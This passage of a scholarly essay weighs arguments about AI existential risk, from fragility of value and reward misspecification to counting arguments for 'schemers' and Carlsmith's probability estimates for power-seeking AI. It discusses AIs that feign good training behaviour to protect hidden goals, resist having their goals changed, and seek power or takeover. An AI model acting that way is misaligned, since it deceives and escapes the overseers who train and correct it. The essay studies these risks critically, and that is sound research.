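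The other claim is that it is hard to get human values into a machine. In MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), Yudkowsky listed the complexity of value among the reasons to expect that friendly AI will take a lot of extra work. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

Yudkowsky compared a nearly correct set of values to a nearly correct telephone number. If you get nine of the ten digits right, you don't reach someone who is 90% like the person you wanted. A commenter on LessWrong answered that human values are more like a phone book, which is still useful if you lose one number.

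The two comparisons show why the claims that value is fragile and that it is complex need separate arguments. A phone number is fragile but simple, and anyone can copy it into a machine. A phone book is complicated, but a few mistakes in it do little harm. The comparisons give us no reason to think that human values resemble one more than the other.

### What the essay argues

*Value is Fragile* supports its claim with imagined minds that have almost all human values but lack one. One mind lacks boredom, another wants only the feeling of discovery, and a third is a machine that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't quite know whether such a machine was possible.

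Boredom gets the most argument. An obvious objection is that any intelligent agent would avoid repetition, because an agent that keeps doing the same thing never finds anything better. One of Yudkowsky's readers therefore thought that many kinds of agents would automatically develop boredom as a means to their goals.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this. A maximizer explores only to find something better, so it has no reason to continue once it is confident that it has found the best option. People still want something new at that point. On his account, evolution turned a useful habit into something we want for its own sake, and it need not have done so.

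This is a good reason to think that a machine could lack our kind of boredom, but it doesn't establish that the resulting future would be worth almost nothing. For that, Yudkowsky relies on the reader's reaction to an experience that repeats forever. The example is an intuition pump, a thought experiment that makes a conclusion feel right without deriving it. Most people probably do react as he expected, but his claim covers every future that doesn't inherit human values in detail, and a few striking cases can't support a claim that broad.

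Some early readers questioned Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. Robin Hanson commented that he had read and considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this conclusion. Another reader thought the claim was not properly defined without a range of possible utility functions, a way of sampling from them, and a definition of "dull". A third agreed that a single agent relentlessly pursuing an imprecise goal would probably produce a dull universe, but thought this required the agent to gain and keep an overwhelming advantage over everything else.

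Yudkowsky has also made a broader claim about small errors. He imagined an exact, 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and said that if you begin to mutate it, the value of what the AI creates falls off rapidly. Each mind in *Value is Fragile* is missing a whole value, so those examples don't illustrate this claim.

### Faces without noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objected to this. She thought the essay showed that value is lost when one of its components is set to zero, which is a strange thing to call fragility and implies little about smaller errors. You could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face.

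But machines that learn to generate faces don't make that mistake. Grace looked at a website of computer-generated faces and found that almost none were obviously misshapen, let alone missing a nose. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, just as someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. She guessed that the plan in 2009 was closer to writing values down. Garfinkel had made a similar point about machines learning things that nobody can write down.

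Grace also argued that human values cover a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree somewhat after thinking for as long as they liked, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their thinking went. An AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than leaving the long-run future to other people. So one has to argue that nobody can align an AI closely enough, not just that nobody can align one perfectly, and we don't know how close is enough.

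She couldn't describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and questioned whether it would be a disaster if an AI cared a little too much about satisfaction relative to joy. She did allow that training might produce a large difference in one way, by creating a system that has a quite different goal, understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goal.

*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) replied point by point. In a separate online discussion, one reader thought the comparison with faces was about the wrong task. A face generator produces typical faces, but an AI that is trying to maximize something looks for whatever scores highest. Similarly, someone who wants a really good essay doesn't look for the most typical one. The face that scores highest on a machine's test for faces may look nothing like a face,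 even if the same machine produces ordinary ones very well.

Another reader pointed out that people are extremely good at recognizing faces but much worse at recognizing good worlds. Some awful plans may look wonderful to us, and a machine that learned from our judgments would learn those mistakes too.

Both replies are fair. Grace's comparison is good evidence that a machine can learn a complicated concept without leaving out a major part of it, so complexity alone doesn't make values hard to learn, but it isn't evidence about what happens when a powerful system searches for an extreme case. The replies don't show that small errors are fatal, though. If small errors were fatal, each of us would have to expect a future optimized for somebody else's values to be nearly worthless. Grace said that anyone who believes this should worry about more general problems than AI.

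### The genie and the broom

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was evidence that values are easier to get into a machine than Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI had thought.

Barnett was writing about what MIRI called value identification, the problem of specifying a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values, and said so at the top of his post. A machine that understands human values doesn't necessarily solve value identification, because it might lie to us or say nothing. GPT-4 does answer, and Barnett thought its ethical judgments were approaching those of an average person. He thought developers would soon be able to ask a similar model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the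 function.

He contrasted this with the stories MIRI had told. In an essay by Yudkowsky, you wish for your mother to be farther from the center of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares said "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic". GPT-4, by contrast, generally does what people mean.

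Other critics had complained more simply that Yudkowsky had wrongly expected AI to have great trouble understanding human values. By Barnett's account, which he called a rough caricature, the three researchers replied that these critics had misunderstood the argument, and that the difficulty had always been making an AI care about human values, not making it understand them. Soares remembered people saying that an AI would of course be able to read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". He has also said that most of the alignment problem is about pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at. Barnett agreed that the three had always expected it to be hard to make an AI care, but he thought they had also expected it to be hard to specify the right values.

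The older texts give the three researchers' reply some support. *Value is Fragile* treats it as a mistake to hope that a superintelligence would notice that its utility function was wrong and rewrite it. According to MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, even a system clever enough to work out what its makers intended must be deliberately built to pursue it. The agenda points out that people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraception.

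But the same agenda supports Barnett. It calls writing out the operators' full intentions in a form a machine can read "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". It then suggests that a machine could learn them, much as a system can learn to recognize cats although nobody can write down the rule. However, Soares wrote in a 2016 paper that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". He also explained the flood in *Fantasia* by saying that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out many other things he cared about.

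Barnett read Bensinger's essay "The genie knows but doesn't care" as partly a warning about writing the wrong utility function, although its title seems to settle the matter in MIRI's favor. On his reading, the genie cares a great deal about the utility function its programmers wrote, but not about what they meant by it.

Barnett seems to be right about the history. MIRI's researchers said early on that understanding would not be enough, but they also treated specifying the right function as a serious problem of its own. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early. One reviewer of Barnett's post plausibly explained that this matters because people had assumed only a superintelligence could extract human values, and by the time one existed it would be too late to use them.

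It is less clear how much easier this makes the problem. Barnett described value identification as finding a function that a machine can optimize safely, but he tested GPT-4 by whether its judgments were about as good as a person's. A function could pass that test and still give a high score to some bizarre outcome that nobody thought to ask about. Barnett answered that a standard above human judgment was unreasonable, and that Yudkowsky hadn't set one, since the genie in Yudkowsky's essay needed only the judgments already in your brain. That is a fair reading of the essay, but it doesn't show that the function is safe to maximize.

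GPT-4 doesn't show that human values are simple, either. One commenter estimated that the model was about 1,000 times the size of the human genome, so it had plenty of room for complicated values.

### A theorem about leaving something out

The complexity of something has a standard mathematical definition, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Yudkowsky argued that this length is large for human values because we value many different things, but he didn't calculate it. The claim about difficulty depends on what engineers can do, and no theorem in this debate settles it. Of the three claims, only the one about fragility has a formal version, and it covers one kind of error.

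Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a person who values several features of the world, which compete for limited resources, and a robot whose goal mentions only some of them. They first prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve a feature its goal does mention.

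That may or may not be bad for the person. Suppose the owner of a factory cares about profit and the health of a river. Each is worth one point per unit above zero and costs two points per unit below zero. The two features together can't add up to more than 10, and the robot's goal mentions only profit. It might take the factory through these states:

| Profit | River health | Value to the owner |
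|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −10 | 0 |
| 110 | −100 | −90 |
| 1,010 | −1,000 | −990 |

At first the robot helps, because it uses resources that were idle. Once the river's health is below zero, each further unit of damage adds one point of profit but takes two points from the owner. The robot keeps damaging the river because its goal doesn't include the river's health.

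The main theorem generalizes this. However low a level of value you name, the robot will eventually push the person's true value to that level or below, provided that:

- the robot's goal is fixed and leaves out at least one feature the person values;
- more of any feature always uses up some of the shared resources;
- the robot gets as close as possible to the highest score its goal allows, or increases the score without limit if there is no highest one;
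- pushing the features far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any level you name;
- an omitted feature can fall far enough.

The fourth condition, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state in terms of compact sets, is easy to miss. Suppose each unit of damage to the river takes one point from the owner instead of two. In the last row of the table, the owner then has 1,010 − 1,000 = 10 points, the most possible in any state. The goal still leaves out the river, but the omission doesn't lower the owner's score. One way to meet the condition is for each feature to matter less and less, relative to the resources it uses, as the person gets more of it.

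The last condition limits what "without bound" means. If the river's health can't fall below −10, the owner's value never falls below 0. A limit like this isn't always reassuring, since an omitted feature could reach its minimum when everyone is dead.

The outcome in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is much milder than in the theorem. A website's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four scores, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the site starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. Scores of 5 each would give 20. But a system that maximizes the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 for each of those and 0 for the others. The total is then about 14.1, which is worse than at the start but not ruinous. The loss is limited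 because, with this constraint, pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

The theorem supports the kind of example in *Value is Fragile*, where a whole value is missing, but it doesn't answer Grace. Suppose the factory robot's goal includes the river but gives it only 90% of its proper weight. The robot will choose a profit of 10 and a river health of 0, which gives the owner the maximum of 10 points. If the robot gives the river 40% of its proper weight, each unit of damage subtracts 0.8 points from its score and adds 1 point for profit, so it ruins the river as before. In this example, an error in the weight is harmless until the robot undervalues the river by half. We don't know where the threshold would be for human values, or whether there is one.

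### Keeping a hand on the wheel

The theorem also depends on giving the robot one goal and never changing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if the robot leaves the omitted features as they are, because any gain by the robot's standard is then also a gain for people. They admit that this is hard to arrange when the list of features is long and unknown.

Their other remedy is for the person to keep updating the goal. The robot must not waste resources, and it must change the world slowly enough for the person to react. The person keeps telling it to improve whichever features currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Under further assumptions about the shape of the utility function, this guarantees improvement until too many features matter equally. If the person can combine both remedies and choose which features to trade off at each step, the process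 converges on the best possible state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this remedy requires the robot not to interfere with the person's ability to change its goal. Omohundro and Bostrom expected an advanced AI to interfere in this way, so the remedy won't much reassure a defender of the classical arguments. But the requirement means that the case for ruin from a slightly wrong goal depends on the argument for goal preservation and on whether people could still overrule the machine.

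A later result concerns errors in a learned goal rather than omissions from it. In "Catastrophic Goodhart" (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied a common way of training language models, in which developers reward a model for high scores but penalize it for departing too far from its original behavior. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. The researchers treated the score as true value plus an error and asked how often very large errors occur.

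If large errors are rare enough, as with a bell curve, and unrelated to true value, relaxing the penalty enough produces as much true value as one likes. If the error has a "heavy tail", meaning that enormous errors are more common, a model can get an arbitrarily high score with no more true value than it had originally. For example, if one answer in a million gets a score that is a billion points too high, those answers add 1,000 points to the average score, while the model behaves as before the rest of the time.

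This is a good reason not to judge a learned goal only by its performance on typical cases. But it is much weaker than Yudkowsky's claim, because the "catastrophe" is that training achieves nothing, not that it destroys what was there before. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso examined some existing reward models and found errors consistent with the safer, light-tailed case, though they warned that future sources of reward might be different.

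## Counting possible goals to predict actual ones

Suppose Yudkowsky was right that very few goals would lead to a future worth having. We still don't know which goal an AI will have. Defenders of the classical arguments often close this gap, openly or not, by counting:

1. An advanced AI could have any of a vast number of final goals.
2. Only a tiny share of those goals would be good for people.
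3. So an AI that people build will probably have a goal that is bad for them.

The conclusion follows only if the AI's actual goal is like a random draw from the goals in the first premise. People rarely state that assumption, and it is false of most things that engineers make. Garfinkel's airplane windows were one counterexample. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) credits him with another, that almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, yet factories build cars every day. We need the same assumption to read the counts of reward functions in Turner's theorems as forecasts.

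Counting would be more worrying if training couldn't tell good goals from bad ones, and Carlsmith's report examines an argument of that kind.

### Goals that score equally well

The report is about "schemers", AIs that try to do well in training because this will get them, or other AIs, more power later. Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a robot from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Its makers reward it for going to location A, but in the long run it wants to go to B. If it goes to B during training, the training process will change it, and it may stop wanting B. So it goes to A until nobody can change it, and then goes to B.

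Omohundro and Bostrom had expected machines to protect their goals, and this is the same idea applied to machine learning. The robot's plan works only if doing well in training leaves its goal more or less intact. Carlsmith thought researchers could test whether it does.

Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. To score well without scheming, it needs a fairly specific goal, such as coins, something very closely correlated with coins, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, because collecting coins helps it get through training whichever of those goals it has. So among possible systems that score highly, there are more schemers than non-schemers. According to what Carlsmith calls the "strict counting argument", training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

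This improves on the argument about car parts because it allows for the effect of training. But it still assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the high-scoring systems, and Carlsmith doesn't see how to justify that. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob went for dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants near Bob for every Mexican one, but if he prefers Mexican food, he might choose Mexican anyway. Training might similarly favor one kind of system over another, however many variants of each there are.

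### The principle of indifference

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected to any argument that we will probably get a certain kind of outcome because there are more possible outcomes of that kind. They thought such arguments depended on the principle of indifference, the rule that you should give all possible outcomes the same probability if you have no reason to favor any of them.

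The probability we get from counting goals depends on how we divide them up, even when our information about the AI stays the same. Suppose we know only that an AI wants either to help people or to make paperclips, staples or thumbtacks. If we count four goals, the chance that it wants to help is 1/4. If we count "helping people" and "making office supplies", the chance is 1/2. If we distinguish between helping its users, helping its developer and helping everyone, but count office supplies once, the chance is 3/4.

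We can't always avoid this problem by finding the most natural division. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives a famous geometrical example, Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random straight line between two points on a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose a random radius and draw the line at right angles to it through a random point on it, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. All three methods are reasonable, so the question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the line.

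Belrose and Pope point out that the principle seems to work for dice because people design them to land on each side equally often. If you applied the principle to every angle at which a die could come to rest, you would expect dice to balance on their corners fairly often.

A commenter on the 2026 post objected that the choice of division hardly matters here, because friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space of goals we might choose. The post's author replied that, of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce one with legs. We would be badly wrong to conclude that animals that intelligent almost never have legs, because evolution favored legs for their usefulness. The example shows that an outcome can have a tiny share under most ways of counting without being improbable, though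 it doesn't show that training will favor friendliness in the same way.

### Why networks don't just memorize

Belrose and Pope's best argument is that the same reasoning has already failed in machine learning. A network "overfits" when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Suppose a network learns the answers to six of ten yes-or-no questions. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to answer the other four, and only one is entirely correct. If we predicted by counting these possibilities, we would give the network a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right.

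The numbers are far worse for real tasks. Belrose and Pope consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and about 10^430,096,561 rules fit all the training examples. The share of those rules that would get even half of the new sums right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. The network still learned to do new sums. Wider networks can represent even more rules that fit the training examples but fail elsewhere, yet they usually do better than narrow networks on new examples.

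Networks can represent the bad rules, so something else must explain why ordinary training avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by deliberately training networks to do well on one set of examples and badly on others. These networks got nearly all their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. Their parameters were usually quite similar to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

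This is strong evidence against predicting what a network will learn by counting possible rules. Belrose and Pope went much further, putting the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith had put the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming that people use fairly standard methods to train goal-directed AIs capable of it.

Refuting an argument for scheming can't by itself justify a probability of 0.1%, because without the argument we don't know how likely scheming is. Belrose and Pope also offered some evidence about training. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when it sees subtle signs that it could escape. But they only briefly summarized this evidence and left the details for later.

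They also said that non-schemers have benign motives by definition, but Carlsmith didn't use the term that way. A system that openly pursues the wrong goal isn't a schemer, so showing that scheming is unlikely would not show that AI systems will have good goals.

### Counting programs instead of rules

Hubinger replied that they had counted the wrong things. He thought that we should count the programs or parameter settings (the values of the numbers that training adjusts) that produce each behavior, and that the arguments he favored had always been about these. A simple behavior uses less of the program, which leaves more ways to fill in the rest, so more programs produce it.

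Suppose every program is 40 bits long and we want one that fits some points on a straight line. Describing the line takes 10 bits, and storing the points one by one takes 30. A program that describes the line has 30 bits left over, which can be anything, so there are 2^30 such programs, or about a billion. A program that stores the points has only 10 bits left to specify what happens everywhere else, so there are 2^10, or 1,024. Programs that describe the line outnumber those that store the points by about a million to one, so counting correctly predicts learning the line rather than memorizing the points.

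Belrose answered that she had counted functions on purpose, and that Hubinger's theory of programs was irrelevant to deep learning. She also denied that his theory was a principle of indifference, because it gives much more probability to short programs. Hubinger said that the extra probability comes from treating each bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Hubinger seems right that the failure of an argument that counts functions doesn't discredit every counting argument. But his own version depends on how closely training a neural network resembles picking a program at random, which nobody in the exchange could say. He conceded that his formal model was not strong evidence for scheming, but valued it because it prevents mistakes in reasoning.

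The new count also doesn't clearly favor schemers. Suppose a helpful system takes 15 of the 40 bits and a schemer with any particular goal takes 18. Then eight times as many programs produce the helpful system as produce any one schemer. If 16 goals would each lead to scheming, schemers outnumber helpful systems by two to one. But if each schemer takes 21 bits instead of 18, helpful systems outnumber schemers by four to one. We have no measurements of these numbers for a real network. Carlsmith complained that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it is and in what sense training selects for it.

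Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended a version of this argument after GPT-5 came out in 2025. He pointed out that counting and simplicity arguments make the same point. An instruction that begins "the goal is" and continues with whatever is in memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. He also thought it was a mistake to consider schemers less likely because scheming requires extra machinery, since asking about an AI powerful enough to deceive people already assumes that it can plan and deceive.

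His argument identifies a real difference between scheming and overfitting. A network that has memorized sums fails on the first new one, but a schemer would keep giving the right answers as long as it thought they mattered. More training examples may therefore do less to rule out scheming. Byrnes accepted that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the system must track both the truth and its story. If training favors systems that compute quickly, schemers become less likely, though he thought the effect might be tiny.

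### Does an AI have a slot for its goal?

Another defense of the argument is that goals are more basic than behavior. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks we may apply the principle of indifference only to whatever explains everything else. If an AI has a kind of slot for its goal, and the goal in that slot determines everything it does, we could treat the goal as random without treating the behavior as random, and the parallel with overfitting would fail.

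Belrose and Pope deny that AI systems are likely to work like this. They think an AI learns many habits that suit different situations, and that we say it has a goal when doing so conveniently summarizes those habits. A general-purpose slot would be wasteful, because the system would have to keep information and skills that are useless for its present goal in case it ever had another.

They add that even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it the way we imagine. In their example, a hospital's computer generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It wouldn't blackmail the hospital's administrator into canceling all surgery, because the second program has only learned what safe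 and risky plans looked like in past cases.

This is a good example of a system that optimizes for something without scheming, though nobody would expect it to scheme. One commenter pointed out that some people seem to have goals, and do scheme, although nobody has found a slot for goals in the human brain. An argument that AI systems won't have goals of this kind has to explain why people do. Belrose said that the section on goals was only a fallback, since the counting argument fails anyway if the principle of indifference is invalid.

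### Counting as a starting point

Carlsmith gave more weight to a weaker version, which he called the "hazy counting argument". On this version, there seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer and still score well, so we should take scheming seriously unless we have a good reason to think training will avoid them. One premise of his later reply is that he has no strong reason to think training favors the goals of non-schemers, so evidence that it does would undermine the argument.

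Carlsmith also calculated how easily training might overcome a bad starting point. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of training can eliminate half of the remaining schemer-like goals. Then 100 steps are enough to cancel the schemers' advantage. Carlsmith had heard that training a very large model might involve more than a million steps. He made up the ratio, and the calculation doesn't show that training will use those steps to eliminate schemers. Training might select against them, because a schemer spends some of its effort on scheming.

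Carlsmith called the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and suspected that he might find scheming plausible partly because the people around him did. Belrose and Pope replied that the hazy argument fails for the same reason as the strict version. There also seem to be many ways for a network to overfit, but it would have been a mistake to give overfitting much weight for that reason.

I think that last step needs care.

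Before anyone had trained large networks, it wasn't unreasonable to expect overfitting, and Belrose and Pope mention that researchers commonly did. Experience then showed that those researchers were wrong. The parallel is evidence that a hazy count can be a poor guide and should be replaced quickly by better evidence, but it doesn't show that the count was worthless when people had nothing else. Belrose later defended the words "no evidence" in the essay's title as a fair description of a negligible amount of evidence.

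### What a repaired argument needs

Counting possible outcomes is good evidence about which one will happen when we know that each is roughly equally likely. Most lottery tickets lose, and the organizers make sure that every ticket has the same chance, so yours will probably lose. Counting can also justify doubt about a very specific guess, such as a detailed map of a planet nobody has seen, when we know almost nothing about the subject.

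Counting possible goals becomes misleading once we have better information. A reviewer of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gave the example of a bent coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every guess about the coin's bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time.

So someone who wants to repair the argument has to say what they are counting, why training would pick from that set in roughly the proportions they assume, and why the training examples don't favor the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem. Astronomically many strange goals would also have fitted those games, but the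 AI didn't learn one of them.

Thorstad makes a similar point about an agent that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. He expects such mistakes to become rarer and less extreme as systems train in a wider range of situations, and says no known example is nearly bad enough to support a prediction of catastrophe.

Byrnes answers that the game-playing AI was far too simple to scheme. A system that understood its training could collect the coin wherever the researchers put it, whatever its actual goal. This is a fair limit on what the experiment shows, but the argument then also needs a claim about the order in which a system learns things, because a system that acquires roughly the intended goal before it can scheme may have no other goal to protect.

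Some defenders of counting accept that training matters most. The commenter who thought friendly goals were rare under almost any way of dividing up the possible goals gave some numbers, which he said were the first he thought of. He put the chance that a randomly chosen superintelligent network is friendly at about 1 in 10^9999. After training on human text, the chance might be about 20%, and after further training perhaps 50%. On those figures, his final estimate depends almost entirely on his beliefs about training.

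## Rebuilding the case premise by premise

Counting possible goals leaves out most of what determines whether AI causes a catastrophe, including how people train the systems, whether they deploy them, and how they respond when something goes wrong. Since 2020, several writers have tried to restate the case with every premise explicit. Most were sympathetic to the classical arguments but kept less of them than one might expect.

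### Ngo's second species

Ngo made an early attempt in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He started from the thought that humans control the fate of gorillas because humans are more intelligent, and that people could lose control to a more intelligent "second species" in the same way. His version has four steps:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be agents that pursue large-scale goals.
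3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo treated agency as a cluster of traits that a system can have to different degrees, such as planning ahead and caring about large-scale outcomes. He asked whether training would produce these traits, instead of using the coherence theorems to show that AIs will have goals. He kept instrumental convergence, but only for agents whose goals are large enough that a lot of power would help achieve them.

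In a 2021 post, *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, he proposed recasting Bostrom's two theses as claims about training. Orthogonality would be about which goals people could train an intelligent system to have. Convergence would be about whether many different training environments produce systems that pursue things like resources. These claims are harder to defend by reasoning alone than Bostrom's, but they are more useful for forecasting, and experiments can provide evidence for or against them.

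### Carlsmith's six premises

The most detailed restatement is Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. He considered Ngo's analysis the closest to his own. He put less weight than earlier writers on a sudden jump in capability or a single dominant system, and tried not to rely on utility functions.

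He was also more careful with the comparison between species, calling the version about chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI.

The report is about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or hacking. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. And their models are accurate enough to show them what they could do with more power. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

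| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
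| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the individual premises. He later condensed the report into *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a chapter in a 2025 collection from Oxford University Press.

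The third premise has much the same role as fragility of value had in the classical case, but it uses a lower standard for safety. A system is safe in Carlsmith's sense if it avoids seeking power in the situations it will actually face, even if its values aren't exactly right. People can partly control those situations by limiting what the system can do and monitoring it. He thought it would be very difficult to build a system that never sought power in any situation. He was much less sure that the lower standard would be so difficult to meet, partly because simply training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

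For the fourth and fifth premises, he had to predict how people would respond to trouble. He expected smaller accidents to come before one costing a trillion dollars, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He pointed out that nuclear accidents led to cutbacks in nuclear power and that countries have held back from cloning humans. But he was pessimistic about international coordination, and thought less responsible developers would pressure the rest to take risks.

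The question of whether value is fragile comes back in the last premise. If AI systems that took over would build a good future anyway, losing power to them might not be a catastrophe. Carlsmith doubted this, but said he hadn't thought about the premise very much.

Carlsmith's 5% is easy to misread because it includes a 35% chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. Someone who is certain that people will be able to build them by then gets about 8% from his other figures, and someone who grants the first three premises gets about 25%. He also considered his estimates tentative. Using low and high estimates for each premise, he got overall probabilities from about 0.1% to about 40%. He worried that most of the people he discussed AI with were already concerned about it, and that very specific stories about the future tend to be wrong.

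The premises can still be disputed, and Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence target the third and fourth. But a critic can now say which premise's probability is too high and by how much. When one commenter contrasted this method with Bostrom's, Carlsmith replied that *Superintelligence* also argues in many steps but doesn't give them probabilities, so it isn't clear how likely Bostrom thinks disaster is.

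### Does multiplying premises bias the answer?

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thought Carlsmith's estimate of 5% was far too low, partly because he had split the argument into steps. People who do this and try to look reasonably uncertain about each step will give each one a probability near one half. Multiplying six such probabilities gives 1/64, or about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 1/8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares suspected that it reflected the number of steps more than the evidence. Yudkowsky had named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

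Multiplying the probabilities of six things gives the probability that they all happen, provided that each probability assumes the earlier things have happened. The danger is that people adjust too little for this. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, and the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. Each thing independently has a 20% chance of going wrong in a careful world and an 80% chance in a careless one. Before we know which world we are in, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives about 6%. The correct figure is about 21%, because each thing that goes wrong makes it more likely that we are in the careless world, where the next is likely to go wrong too.

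The right answer is the average of 0.2⁴ and 0.8⁴, which is about 21%. Each step that goes wrong is evidence that the world is careless, so the later steps should get higher probabilities. The four steps should get about 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, which multiply to about 21%.

Small errors in the probabilities also compound. If we raise each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten percentage points and the last to 100%, their product rises from 5% to nearly 13%. If we lower all six by ten points, it falls below 2%.

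Carlsmith had anticipated some of this and included a version with only three premises. He gave 65% to the systems being feasible, 35% to alignment being much harder, and 20% to the systems then causing a catastrophe, which comes to about 4.6%. So halving the number of steps made almost no difference. This is only weak evidence that he avoided the bias, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps.

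Soares tried the same test on himself. His three probabilities, 85%, 95% and 95%, multiply to 77%. With six premises he got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he had committed the fallacy too. But an eight-point drop is small compared with the gap between 77% and 5%. Putting only his figure for alignment into Carlsmith's three-premise version raises the total to about 12%, and also using his figure for the last premise raises it to 59%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about AI and how people will respond to it.

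Soares thought, for example, that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so there would rarely be a useful warning. He also expected people to waste any warning they got, just as he thought they had wasted the lessons of the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but thought an AI that killed 50 million people would provoke an extreme worldwide reaction. He was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, because a world that has already suffered the damage described in the fourth is more likely to lose control altogether. Raising that probability from 40% to 80% would double his total to about 10%.

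Soares also argued that survival needs several things to go right. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of all three is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that we might survive even if some of them are missing. If we assume that we survive when all three hold and have even odds otherwise, the chance of survival is about 61%.

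*Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) is the post where Carlsmith first shared his report. In the discussion of it, Gregory Lewis defended breaking a forecast into steps. He said good forecasters often do this because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. He added that listing several fairly likely-sounding routes to an outcome can make it seem more likely than it is.

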